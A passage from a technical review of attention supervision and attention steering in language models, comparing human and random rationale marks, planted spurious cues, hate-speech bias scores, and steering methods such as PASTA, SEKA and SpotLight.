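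Human marks did much better than random ones in one case, when DeBERTa was trained on 500 hate speech posts. It scored 0.39 unguided, between 0.44 and 0.64 with random marks, and between 0.69 and 0.71 with human marks for four of the five losses. With all 14,102 posts, it scored between 0.71 and 0.74 with either kind of mark. The annotators' knowledge apparently helped the model learn the task from few examples but was unnecessary when it had more labels. Human marks also beat random ones when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a misleading cue in the training data. The results on comments for and against a topic add little evidence, because the test set has only 21 examples.

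Guidance could also lower performance. Without guidance, DeBERTa trained on all the long film reviews scored 0.70 on DynaSent, a set of sentences that are difficult for models. With guidance, its average score across the five losses was 0.47 with human marks and 0.45 with random ones, although every guided model scored at least 0.93 on the film reviews. Four of the five losses used a lower learning rate than the unguided model, which may partly explain the drop.

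### Does the loss act as noise?

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the attention loss works mainly as noise that keeps a network from overfitting, or memorising its training examples instead of learning a general rule. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that a hostile review was as likely to be labelled positive as negative. A network can then reduce its training loss only by memorising. Without guidance, BERT began memorising after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The guided models did not begin memorising, and their losses changed in much the same way whether the marks were human or random.

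Another loss in their experiments spread attention evenly over all the tokens in each text. Models trained with it performed about as well as unguided ones. This fits the noise explanation, because an even target doesn't single out different words in each text. It also suggests that flatter attention alone didn't cause the improvement.

The shuffled-label run shows that an attention loss can hinder memorising, but not that this is why accuracy rose when the labels were correct. A large attention loss can also outweigh the task loss, which would slow the learning of real patterns as much as the memorising of shuffled labels. The noise explanation is therefore a reasonable inference but not yet established. Adding another kind of noise, or stopping the unguided training earlier, would show whether the same gains are possible without an attention loss.

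### Why the two controls disagree

Random targets helped nearly as much as real ones in the experiment with 500 reviews, but hurt in the one with 550,000 sentence pairs. The most obvious difference between the experiments is the amount of data. Suppose the attention loss reduces memorising regardless of which words are marked, and also teaches the model a little about which words matter. With 500 reviews, memorising is the main danger, so random targets would provide most of the benefit. With 550,000 sentence pairs, there is little memorising to prevent, so random targets would only disturb the attention, which would fit the drop from 89.77 to 89.50. The annotators' knowledge would then account for the difference between real and shuffled targets, which was 0.67 points on SNLI and 1.91 on MNLI.

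The results on SST agree with this. With all 6,541 sentences, unguided BERT scored 0.89. For each of the five losses, human marks scored 0 to 0.02 higher than random ones. Stacey and colleagues measured an effect of about this size, but they needed 25 runs to measure it reliably.

The targets differ too. Those of Stacey and colleagues put all the attention on the marked words, so a shuffled target could be almost entirely different from the real one. The softmax targets of Herrewijnen and colleagues are much flatter. In an average long film review, each of the 33 marked tokens gets 0.0050 and every other token gets 0.0018. If the control marks 33 other tokens, the overlap between the human target $t$ and the random target $t'$ is

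$$\sum_i \min(t_i, t'_i) = 1 - 33 \times (0.0050 - 0.0018) \approx 0.90$$

The two kinds of training therefore had nearly the same attention targets, so it makes sense that they produced similar models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because random marks still did almost as well on the short reviews, where an average of 10 out of 22 tokens are marked and the overlap is only 0.56.

Tuning may have favoured the human marks more in Stacey and colleagues' experiment than in Herrewijnen and colleagues'. If Stacey and colleagues kept the heads and loss weight they had chosen with the real explanations, their control was at a disadvantage. Herrewijnen and colleagues list one learning rate and one loss weight for each loss and training size, so both kinds of mark apparently shared them. They also guided only the average of the heads, which is a looser constraint.

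The tasks may also matter. The judgement in a film review usually appears in many places, so a model that misses some of the marked words can find others. In a sentence pair, the label may depend on a single word in each sentence. All these explanations are inferences from two experiments that differ in several ways. A cleaner test would run both controls on one task, with the same targets and tuning, and vary only the number of training examples.

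### Other tasks and models

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tried the method more broadly. They fine-tuned four models of 110 to 160 million parameters (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 14 versions of tasks such as spotting arguments, hate speech or people's names. They supervised the last layer's attention and ran each combination three times.

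| Model | Tasks with a higher average (of 14) | Of these, consistent across runs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 |

Guidance raised the average in 27 of the 56 combinations, about as many as chance would produce. But five of BERT's six gains were consistent, and one was large. Guidance raised BERT's F1 score by 14 per cent when the model had to spot arguments on topics absent from its training data, compared with 1 per cent on familiar topics. None of the other three models gained on the new topics. Kamp and colleagues mostly kept default settings, so better tuning might have produced more gains, but someone who simply adds an attention loss to a new task can't count on an improvement.

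They also compared two ways of combining several annotators' highlights of hate speech. Marking every word that any annotator chose mostly worked better than marking only the words they all chose. The disputed words may carry useful information, or the stricter marking may have left too few words to learn from.

Guiding attention can improve a model's explanations without improving its accuracy. On hate speech, Eilertsen and colleagues report explanations 2.4 times better than those of existing methods, with comparable results on other measures. Ferreira and colleagues find that when guidance does improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, greater reliance on the marked words does not seem to be the cause.

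### Attention from a copy that has seen the solution

The experiments so far used small classifiers and marks from people. Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, published in September 2026, supervise the attention of language models that solve competition mathematics. The knowledge comes from a verified solution to each problem, in four steps:

1. The student, a Qwen3 model, reads a problem and writes an attempt at solving it.
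2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, reads the problem, the verified solution and the student's attempt.
3. At each word of the attempt, the teacher produces probabilities for the next word and attention weights over everything before it.
4. One loss pulls the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. Another does the same for the last layer's attention, averaged over the heads.

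The teacher can attend to the verified solution, which the student is not given. Arib and colleagues therefore drop that part of the teacher's attention and rescale the rest to sum to 1. For example, if the teacher gives 0.40 of its attention to the solution, 0.36 to the problem and 0.24 to the attempt so far, the student's target is 0.60 on the problem and 0.40 on the attempt. The solution still influences the target, because the teacher computed the other weights with the solution in its input.

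The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on four sets of competition problems, with 12 attempts per problem.

| Model | Before this training | Next-word loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.75 | 29.04 | 34.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.80 | 42.36 | 50.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.57 | 49.45 | 55.42 |

These gains are much larger than those in the text classifiers with plenty of data. For the 4B model, however, about half of the 8.4-point lead exists because training on next-word probabilities alone made the model worse than it was before. During that training, its attempts grew from 1,100 to 6,100 tokens while its accuracy on the training problems fell. With the attention loss, the attempts stayed under 1,600 tokens.

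More guidance was not better. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average score depended on the weight of the attention loss as follows:

| Attention-loss weight | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 33.75 | 34.02 | 32.85 | 31.82 |

The difference between the first two weights is too small to mean much. The fall from 34.02 to 31.82 is more convincing, because three runs of the 4B model with different random seeds varied by only about 0.3 points. Arib and colleagues think a large weight trains the student to copy the attention at the expense of the next-word probabilities. Supervising more layers also lowered the score, to 32.54 with the last two and 31.04 with the last three. All of these results are still above the 29.04 that the 1.7B model reached without attention supervision.

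It is less clear that the teacher's attention is useful because of the solution. Arib and colleagues tested one partly random target, in which the attention taken from the solution went to shuffled positions in the problem. This target scored 32.15, below the normal method (34.02) but above a version that distributed that attention according to the teacher's own weights (31.39). The rest of the target still came from the teacher, so this is not a full random-token control.

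The attention loss might also help simply by keeping the student close to the model it started from. That would explain why the length of its attempts stayed stable, but not why training on the attention loss alone raised the 1.7B model from 28.75 to 30.97, because a copy of the student given the same input would have nothing to teach it. But besides seeing the solution, the teacher ran in Qwen3's thinking mode, a setting for longer reasoning, and the student did not. Testing a teacher in thinking mode without the solution would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the answer.

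## Does attention supervision make a model drop a misleading cue?

A guided model can become more accurate and still rely on a misleading cue. It may learn more about the right words from guidance but use that knowledge only when the cue is missing. The small gains on sentence pairs where common shortcuts fail are therefore encouraging, but they don't prove that guidance makes a model drop a misleading cue. A direct test needs a cue that researchers can remove or reverse without changing anything else in the text.

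### Why researchers plant the cue

In most datasets, nobody knows all the cues. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that adds a timestamp to the corner of each image. A network may learn to predict cancer from the timestamp. Anyone who knows about the timestamp can erase it and see whether the prediction changes, but people can't anticipate every such artefact. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe the same problem in text, citing film-review classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

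When researchers plant a cue, they know what to look for, but the network may not use the cue. Zhou and colleagues examined pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on these pictures did well on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone. High accuracy with the cue present therefore doesn't show what a network relies on.

Bastings and colleagues inserted special tokens into copies of real texts and labelled the copies according to those tokens alone, so the other words did not help predict the label. BERT and LSTM classifiers trained partly on these copies were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time on new texts containing the tokens, while classifiers trained only on the original texts were right half the time. Training on the copies lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over three kinds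 of cue, so testing only on ordinary texts would not have revealed the problem.

The flipped-cue test keeps the words informative but makes the cue point to the wrong label. A model that always follows the cue has an F1 score of 0, one that guesses scores about 0.5, and one that ignores the cue does as well as it does on unaltered texts. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses such a test on fine-tuned language models, with cues related to sycophancy and gender, though its remedy doesn't guide attention.

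### Punctuation that gives away the label

In the experiment with 500 film reviews described earlier, Herrewijnen and colleagues planted the cue by changing every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark to the symbol assigned to the review's label. A long review therefore repeated the cue in almost every sentence.

They then guided models with the same five losses as in their other experiments, using human or random marks. The table gives BERT's F1 scores, averaged over three runs, for each share of training reviews with the cue. In cells with two numbers, the first is for human marks and the second for random marks. With the cue intact, every version scored at least 0.99.

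| Attention loss | 25% cue: unaltered | 25% cue: flipped | 50% cue: unaltered | 50% cue: flipped | 75% cue: unaltered | 75% cue: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| squared error | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| divergence | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.88 / 0.73 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
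| absolute error | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| mass off the marks | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.23 / 0.11 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| order loss | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

When 75 per cent of the reviews contained the cue, supervising attention with human marks and a squared error raised the score on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83. Random marks raised it only to 0.57, so the annotators' knowledge helped. But the guided model scored 0.01 on flipped reviews. Although it had learned to judge reviews by their words, it followed the cue almost every time the two disagreed.

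The marks probably helped BERT learn the words from few examples. BERT needed the words only for the 125 of the 500 reviews that lacked the cue, and without guidance it had learned little from 100 or 200 ordinary reviews.

Supervision moved attention toward the marked tokens, raising the chance that a marked token had more attention than an unmarked one from 0.49 to 0.69. But the softmax target gives every unmarked token a small weight, so a cue of 25 exclamation marks in an average review keeps 0.046 of the attention even when the network matches the target perfectly. The attention loss doesn't limit the size of the value vectors, so the network can make up for a low weight by making them larger. A weight of 0.046 on vectors ten times as long contributes as much as a weight of 0.46 on the original ones. The cue can also reach [CLS] through the unguided layers.

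### A larger effect in DeBERTa

DeBERTa relied less on the cue to begin with, and guidance helped it more:

| Attention loss | 25% cue: unaltered | 25% cue: flipped | 50% cue: unaltered | 50% cue: flipped | 75% cue: unaltered | 75% cue: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| absolute error | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.37 / 0.20 |
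| divergence | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| mass off the marks | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| order loss | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.45 / 0.31 |
| squared error | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.06 / 0.06 |

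With the cue in 75 per cent of the reviews, human marks and an absolute error raised the flipped-cue score from 0.05 to 0.37, compared with 0.20 for random marks. The model relied on the cue less, but a score of 0.37 is still worse than guessing, and a model that ignored the cue would have scored about 0.94. The closest any version came to ignoring it was with the cue in a quarter of the reviews, where the same loss reached 0.73 on flipped reviews and 0.89 on unaltered ones. (On images of digits with a misleading colour, attention guidance raised accuracy from 0.1 to 64.9 per cent in *Learning to Look*.)

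The advantage over random marks is also uncertain. The 0.37 has a standard deviation of 0.24, so one run could easily have scored 0.13 and another 0.61. The paper reports the same 0.24 for all three shares of the cue, so this number may be a mistake. Kamp and colleagues likewise found that guidance doesn't reliably make models trained with different random seeds agree.

Order loss's higher score at 75 per cent, 0.45, is misleading. With random marks, its average on reviews with the cue intact was 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.38. This fits two runs that scored 1.00 and one that gave every review the same label, which would score 0.33. A failed run like that scores higher on flipped reviews than a model that has learned the task but follows the cue. A flipped-cue score means little unless the model also does well on reviews with the cue intact.

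The squared-error results are the same for human and random marks, including how well the attention matched the human marks. With the other losses, training on random marks brought that match close to chance, so the paper probably printed one set of results twice.

Across both models there are 30 comparisons on flipped reviews. Human marks did better in 16, random marks in 2, and 12 were ties, many of them near zero. This is better evidence for the annotators' knowledge than the accuracy results on ordinary reviews. Still, random marks also helped DeBERTa. The next table averages its flipped-cue scores over the five losses:

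| | 25% cue | 50% cue | 75% cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| unguided | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| random marks | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| human marks | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Herrewijnen and colleagues never placed random marks on "!" or "?", so both kinds of guidance discouraged attention to the misleading cue. A control that allowed random marks on this punctuation would show how much of the benefit came from discouraging that attention. Spreading attention evenly over all tokens didn't help BERT, which scored 0.05, 0.00 and 0.00 on flipped reviews.

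It is also unclear how the guidance changed DeBERTa's decisions. With an absolute error and the cue in 75 per cent of reviews, the chance that a marked token received more attention than an unmarked one rose only from 0.58 to 0.61. In BERT it rose far more, but the flipped-cue score hardly changed. The attention measure doesn't separate punctuation from other unmarked tokens, so it may have missed the change that affected DeBERTa's decisions. The SHAP explanations didn't reflect DeBERTa's reduced reliance on the cue either.

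### Stronger guidance

The models in these tables may have had too little guidance. Herrewijnen and colleagues also tested values of $\lambda$ up to about 150 with the cue in half of the training reviews. They used a squared error for BERT and an absolute error for DeBERTa. With human marks, the flipped-cue scores clearly rose as $\lambda$ increased.

The paper lists no separate search for $\lambda$ in the cue experiment, so the tables probably use the values that worked best on ordinary reviews. For BERT with a squared error, the value was 0.34, near the bottom of this range.

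### Causal words in a language model

In *CAT* (causal attention tuning), Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied attention supervision to language models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The method's annotations link each important word to the earlier words that determine it. In one example, someone at 659 feet wants to know how much farther they must go to reach the end of a cave 762 feet deep, and the answer, 103, depends on "659 feet" and "762 feet".

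People write a few such examples, and another language model, ChatGLM-4-air, uses them as a pattern for labelling the rest. This costs about 14 cents per million tokens of training text. Training then works as follows:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads and layers.
2. Take each position $i$ from which the model has to predict a word with marked causes.
3. Compute $C_i$, the mean attention weight on the marked tokens, and $N_i$, the mean weight on the other tokens up to that position.
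4. Add a loss if the ratio of the two is below a threshold $\alpha$:

$$L_{\text{attention}} = \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\ \alpha - \frac{C_i}{N_i}\right)$$

Han and colleagues call this Re-Attention. The loss weight shrinks by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$ after each pass through the data, so the guidance is strongest at the start.

They mostly set $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.35, which seems undemanding. In "awful film , truly !", the marked words have a mean weight of 0.15 and the others 0.233, a ratio of 0.64, so the loss would be zero despite the attention on "!". But language models often give much of their attention to a token with little meaning, such as the first one. Suppose the first of 41 tokens has 0.70 of the attention and the other 40, three of them marked, have 0.0075 each. Then $N_i$ is 0.0257 and the ratio is 0.29, so an $\alpha$ of 0.3 would require slightly more attention on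 the marked tokens than on the unmarked ones after the first.

This loss doesn't specifically target attention to the misleading cue, so the model can satisfy it by moving attention from the first token to the marked words without reducing attention to the cue.

### The Spurious Token Game

To test the method, Han and colleagues invented a task in which a model reads eight attributes of a person and predicts whether the risk of cancer is high or low. Three attributes determine the answer. The risk is high if

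$$1.2 \times \text{smoking} + 0.7 \times \text{weight} - \text{exercise} \ge 7.2$$

Three other attributes are misleading cues. In the training data, the value for yellow fingers is 1.5 times the value for smoking, clothing size equals weight, and the value for hormones is half the value for exercise, all rounded down. The last two attributes, room size and a gene, are irrelevant.

For example, a person with 8 for smoking, 6 for weight and 3 for exercise has a total of 10.8, so the risk is high. In the training data, this person would have 12 for yellow fingers, 6 for clothing size and 1 for hormones. The out-of-distribution test draws the cues at random, so they might be 2, 1 and 4. The risk is still high, but a model that inferred the causes from the cues would calculate a total of about −5.7 and predict low risk.

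Since clothing size always equals weight in training, a model cannot learn from any amount of such data which of them matters. Guidance supplies that information. The test uses random cues, which makes it milder than a flipped-cue test, because a model that relies entirely on the cue is right about half the time rather than almost never.

The easy version of the game has training sets of 400, 800 and 1,600 examples. The hard version has 3,000 examples and 14 variables, and each answer is a number from 0 to 100. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy in per cent, without and with CAT. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

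| Model and training | 400 examples | 800 examples | 1,600 examples | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, all parameters | 53.50 → 63.75 | 60.75 → 66.25 | 65.25 → 77.00 | 4.10 → 6.10 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, LoRA | 59.25 → 65.50 | 56.75 → 63.50 | 61.50 → 69.50 | 5.90 → 9.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all parameters | 53.50 → 62.50 | 79.00 → 79.00 | 79.75 → 83.25 | 25.40 → 55.90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 78.50 → 78.50 | 82.00 → 88.00 | 82.00 → 84.25 | 38.70 → 46.10 |
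| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 86.25 → 89.00 | 64.50 → 90.50 | 88.25 → 89.25 | 49.60 → 58.50 |

CAT raised accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings and left it unchanged in the other two. The average gain was 7.56 points, and the median was about 6. The two largest gains, 26 and 30.5 points, make up more than a third of the total.

Some of these gains reflect better learning of the task in general, because in-distribution accuracy also rose, by 3.95 points on average. If a model relies less on the cues, the gap between its accuracy with and without them should shrink. The next table averages the five rows above:

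| | 400 examples | 800 examples | 1,600 examples | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in-distribution | 70.4 → 81.0 | 90.8 → 91.8 | 95.8 → 96.0 | 46.0 → 50.0 |
| out-of-distribution | 66.2 → 71.9 | 68.6 → 77.5 | 75.4 → 80.7 | 24.7 → 35.2 |

With 400 examples, the gap grew from 4 points to 9, so CAT mostly taught the models to do the task, including by using the cues. With 1,600 examples, in-distribution accuracy was already near its ceiling and the gap shrank from 20 points to 15, so the guidance reduced the models' reliance on the cues but didn't eliminate it. Outside the two settings with the largest gains, the gap shrank by only 1.2 points on average.

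With 800 examples, Llama scored 64.5 per cent without guidance and 90.5 with it, nearly matching its in-distribution accuracy of 93.5. But the low unguided score may come from an unlucky run, because the unguided model scored 86.25 with 400 examples and 88.25 with 1,600. Han and colleagues attribute the drop at 800 to instability caused by the cues. They used only one random seed, so the results can't distinguish the two explanations.

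They also tried several values of $\alpha$ for each guided model on the easy game, while the unguided model had no equivalent setting to tune. They list no separate data for choosing $\alpha$ in their description of the game. If they chose it by the test results, the reported gains are somewhat too high. With 400 test examples, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

A larger $\alpha$ helped up to a point. In TinyLlama, attention to the causal words kept rising with $\alpha$, but accuracy eventually fell, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Han and colleagues think a large $\alpha$ disrupts attention patterns the model learned in its original training. A misleading cue may therefore still influence a model even at the largest $\alpha$ it can use before accuracy falls.

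They report no control with random targets. The gains might therefore come partly from moving attention away from the first token, or from the extra loss itself, regardless of which words it targets. Marking three random attributes instead of smoking, weight and exercise would test this. Marking the three misleading cues would be a stronger test, since it should make the model worse if the choice of marked attributes matters.

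On existing sets of arithmetic and science questions, CAT raised accuracy in 32 of 35 comparisons, by 1.56 points on average. These questions contain no planted cue, so the gains don't show whether the models stopped using misleading cues.

### Names of groups in hate speech

Naturally occurring cues are harder to test but matter more in practice. Many hateful posts name the group they attack, so a classifier may flag harmless posts that mention the same group. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Besides highlighting words, annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named any group it targeted. In normal posts, every word had the same attention target.

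To measure bias, they counted hateful and offensive posts together as toxic and computed three AUC scores for each of ten groups. Each score is the chance that the model rates a random toxic post as more toxic than a random normal one, but the posts come from different sets:

| Score | Toxic posts | Normal posts |
|---|---|---|
| subgroup | mention the group | mention the group |
| BPSN | don't mention the group | mention the group |
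| BNSP | mention the group | don't mention the group |

BPSN is the most direct test of the cue. It falls when a model rates harmless posts about a group as more toxic than abuse that doesn't mention the group. To combine the groups' scores $m_s$, Mathew and colleagues used a mean that gives low scores extra weight:

$$M = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s=1}^{10} m_s^{-5}\right)^{-1/5}$$

If nine groups scored 0.80 and one scored 0.60, the ordinary mean would be 0.78, but $M$ would be 0.757. The results were as follows:

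| Model | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unguided | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT, guided | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| recurrent network, unguided | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| recurrent network, guided | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 |

BERT improved on all three scores. The recurrent network's BPSN score fell to 0.636, although the paper's text describes an improvement on every measure. Eilertsen and colleagues list 0.691 for the same result in their table, so 0.636 may be a misprint. The paper included no random-token control and reports no variation between runs.

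Eilertsen and colleagues repeated the test on the same collection in 2025 and found almost no effect. They compared BERT without guidance with BERT at an attention-loss weight of 100:

| | No guidance | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| correlation of attention with the highlights | −0.084 | 0.649 |
| subgroup | 0.7165 | 0.7157 |
| BPSN | 0.7170 | 0.7192 |
| BNSP | 0.8169 | 0.8204 |

Guidance changed the model's attention greatly but barely changed its bias scores. Even without guidance, the paper's model had a BNSP score of 0.817, compared with 0.763 for the guided BERT of Mathew and colleagues. The paper uses the comparison with that BERT to present its high BNSP score as a benefit of guidance, but something else in the set-up must account for most of the difference.

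Eilertsen and colleagues guided only one attention head and used no attention loss for normal posts, whereas Mathew and colleagues trained the model to spread its attention evenly across the words of normal posts. The treatment of normal posts could matter because the highlights in hateful posts often include slurs and names of groups. A model guided only on toxic posts learns to attend to such words, and training it to attend evenly to normal posts discourages it from singling out those words there.

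In one of Eilertsen and colleagues' examples, a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, the guided head gave over 99 per cent of its attention to the slur, but the model still correctly classified the post as normal. Attention on a possible cue evidently doesn't mean that the cue decides the label. A closer counterpart to the flipped-cue test would replace the name of one group with another in otherwise identical posts and count how often the model's label changes.

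## Does direct stimulation keep a language model on the right part of its input?

Direct stimulation might keep a trained model away from a misleading cue without retraining it. Researchers have tested supervised models by planting a cue and then flipping it, but the main steering papers don't include this test. Their closest tests use prompts in which something competes with the relevant text, such as an outdated fact, the rest of a long biography or many irrelevant passages.

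### Outdated facts and long biographies

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on CounterFact, a dataset of invented changes to facts. A prompt might say that Kevin Garnett was previously a professional basketball player but is currently a professional baseball player, and then ask what he plays. The model learned the old fact in training, and that fact also appears in the prompt, but PASTA highlights the new one. The score is the percentage of prompts for which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

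Their other test, BiasBios, consists of professional biographies, and the model has to choose each person's occupation from a list of 28. The first sentence of each biography, which PASTA highlights, mentions the occupation. The rest describes the person's career and may suggest a different occupation. The table gives both scores as percentages, from 5,000 test prompts per task.

| Method | CounterFact, LLaMA-7B | CounterFact, GPT-J | BiasBios, LLaMA-7B | BiasBios, GPT-J |
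|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain prompt | 58.50 | 42.14 | 87.36 | 72.76 |
| asterisks around the span | 57.74 | 44.50 | 90.62 | 74.14 |
| three worked examples in the prompt | 87.45 | 68.34 | 88.79 | 72.98 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | 98.82 | 99.54 | 93.54 | 80.84 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on this task too | 99.60 | 98.62 | 95.28 | 94.96 |

Steering nearly solves CounterFact, even with attention heads chosen on other tasks, but the task suits it unusually well. The highlighted sentence contains the answer and the only serious competing answer is in the sentence next to it, so the model just has to prefer one sentence to the other. On BiasBios, GPT-J gained 8 points with heads chosen on other tasks and 22 with heads chosen on a set of tasks that included BiasBios, so much of the benefit depended on having labelled examples of the task.

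Li and colleagues repeated both tests on newer models to compare PASTA with SEKA, which edits the keys of the marked words.

| Model | CounterFact: plain | asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | BiasBios: plain | asterisks | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.00 | 57.70 | 97.16 | 99.02 | 79.84 | 82.94 | 89.58 | 91.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.04 | 56.24 | 92.70 | 99.08 | 76.08 | 80.60 | 86.32 | 88.74 |
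| Qwen3-14B | 37.56 | 45.52 | 76.84 | 98.92 | 85.22 | 90.94 | 88.46 | 90.28 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.04 | 57.56 | 78.36 | 98.04 | 89.90 | 91.00 | 82.58 | 92.42 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.34 | 48.72 | 68.30 | 98.86 | 91.26 | 92.90 | 94.72 | 93.04 |

SEKA scored at least 98 on CounterFact with every model. PASTA was less dependable, and with Gemma3-4B it scored lower on BiasBios than the model did without steering. On BiasBios, SEKA beat plain asterisks by 8 points with the two smaller Qwen models, but the two methods scored within 1.5 points of each other with the other three models.

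BiasBios was originally a dataset for studying gender bias, so it is relevant to misleading cues in a way these scores don't measure. One of its biographies begins "Mary is an Associate Professor". A model may have learned to associate some occupations with women's names, and highlighting the sentence raises attention to "Mary" as well as "Professor". The steering papers report accuracy but not whether the predicted occupation changes with the name, so we can't tell whether steering makes the model rely on the name more or less.

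### One relevant passage among many

Irrelevant passages can make a language model much less accurate. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answering questions with prompts of about 128,000 tokens. The model's accuracy was 87.0 per cent when all the distracting passages were easy, 72.5 per cent when a tenth were hard, and 62.0 per cent when all were hard.

That experiment didn't involve steering, but Li and colleagues tested steering on prompts with 30 passages, only one of which held the answer. Language models tend to miss an answer in the middle of such a prompt. When SEKA highlighted roughly passages 5 to 25, the models found more of the answers there. Highlighting all 30 helped mostly with answers at the beginning and end, and could make results in the middle slightly worse. With PASTA, the models generally did worse than without steering.

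Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, modified SEKA in two ways. Their method removes the directions that keys share after relevant and irrelevant questions, and it gives each head a graded weight instead of switching it on or off. They placed the relevant passage at seven positions in turn and averaged the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Plain | SEKA | PRISM-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
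| Qwen3-4B | 45.47 | 49.14 | 51.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.69 | 50.29 | 52.71 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.13 | 60.86 | 62.57 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.36 | 47.71 | 49.29 |
| Gemma3-12B | 51.64 | 55.57 | 54.43 |

These gains are real, but they don't show that steering separates the right passage from the wrong ones. The highlight covered passages 4 to 25, so at least 21 of the 22 highlighted passages were distractors, and all 22 were when the answer was in the first or last passage. The method mainly corrects the models' tendency to underuse the middle of the input.

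Venkateswaran and Contractor ran a more direct test with SpotLight, which adds a bias to attention only where the marked text receives less than a target share. They used 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each with ten paragraphs, and highlighted the two facts needed for the answer. SpotLight raised the average share of exactly right answers from 0.50 to 0.55 across seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, while PASTA reached 0.52. SpotLight's gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.06.

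That is a small improvement, given that SpotLight pushes the model's attention towards exactly the right evidence. It suggests that overlooking the evidence caused only some of the errors, although exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Anyone who knows which two facts matter could instead delete the paragraphs without them, but Venkateswaran and Contractor didn't compare SpotLight with that.

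### Following instructions at the expense of the answer

Instructions are easier to highlight, because whoever writes the prompt knows where they are. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum length. On average, models followed every instruction in 43 per cent of these prompts. SpotLight raised this to 51 per cent and PASTA to 44 per cent. With ten instructions per prompt, unsteered models followed all ten in 10 to 21 per cent of cases, and steered models did so in 13 to 28 per cent.

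SpotLight also helped in conversations. Over five turns, accuracy fell by an average of 9.3 per cent with SpotLight and 18.2 per cent without steering. Repeating the instructions at every turn is simpler, and in one comparison it reduced the drop without steering from about 20 per cent to about 5 per cent.

But a model can follow an instruction so closely that it neglects the rest of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-J to name a person's occupation in JSON format. PASTA raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 28.83 to 91.50 per cent, but the share that were both valid JSON and correct fell from 25.09 to 18.63 per cent. About 87 per cent of the answers in valid JSON were correct before steering, and only 20 per cent were afterwards. With LLaMA-7B, PASTA raised both the share in valid JSON and the share that were also correct.

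They also measured fluency by the variety of two- and three-word sequences, which is low in repetitive text. When GPT-J had to replace "he" and "she" with "they", PASTA with heads from other tasks raised accuracy from 39.88 to 91.62 per cent but lowered fluency from 5.91 to 3.00. Zhang and colleagues discarded results below 3.0, so this one barely met the cutoff. Li and colleagues later changed this task's scoring because the original could reward an empty answer.

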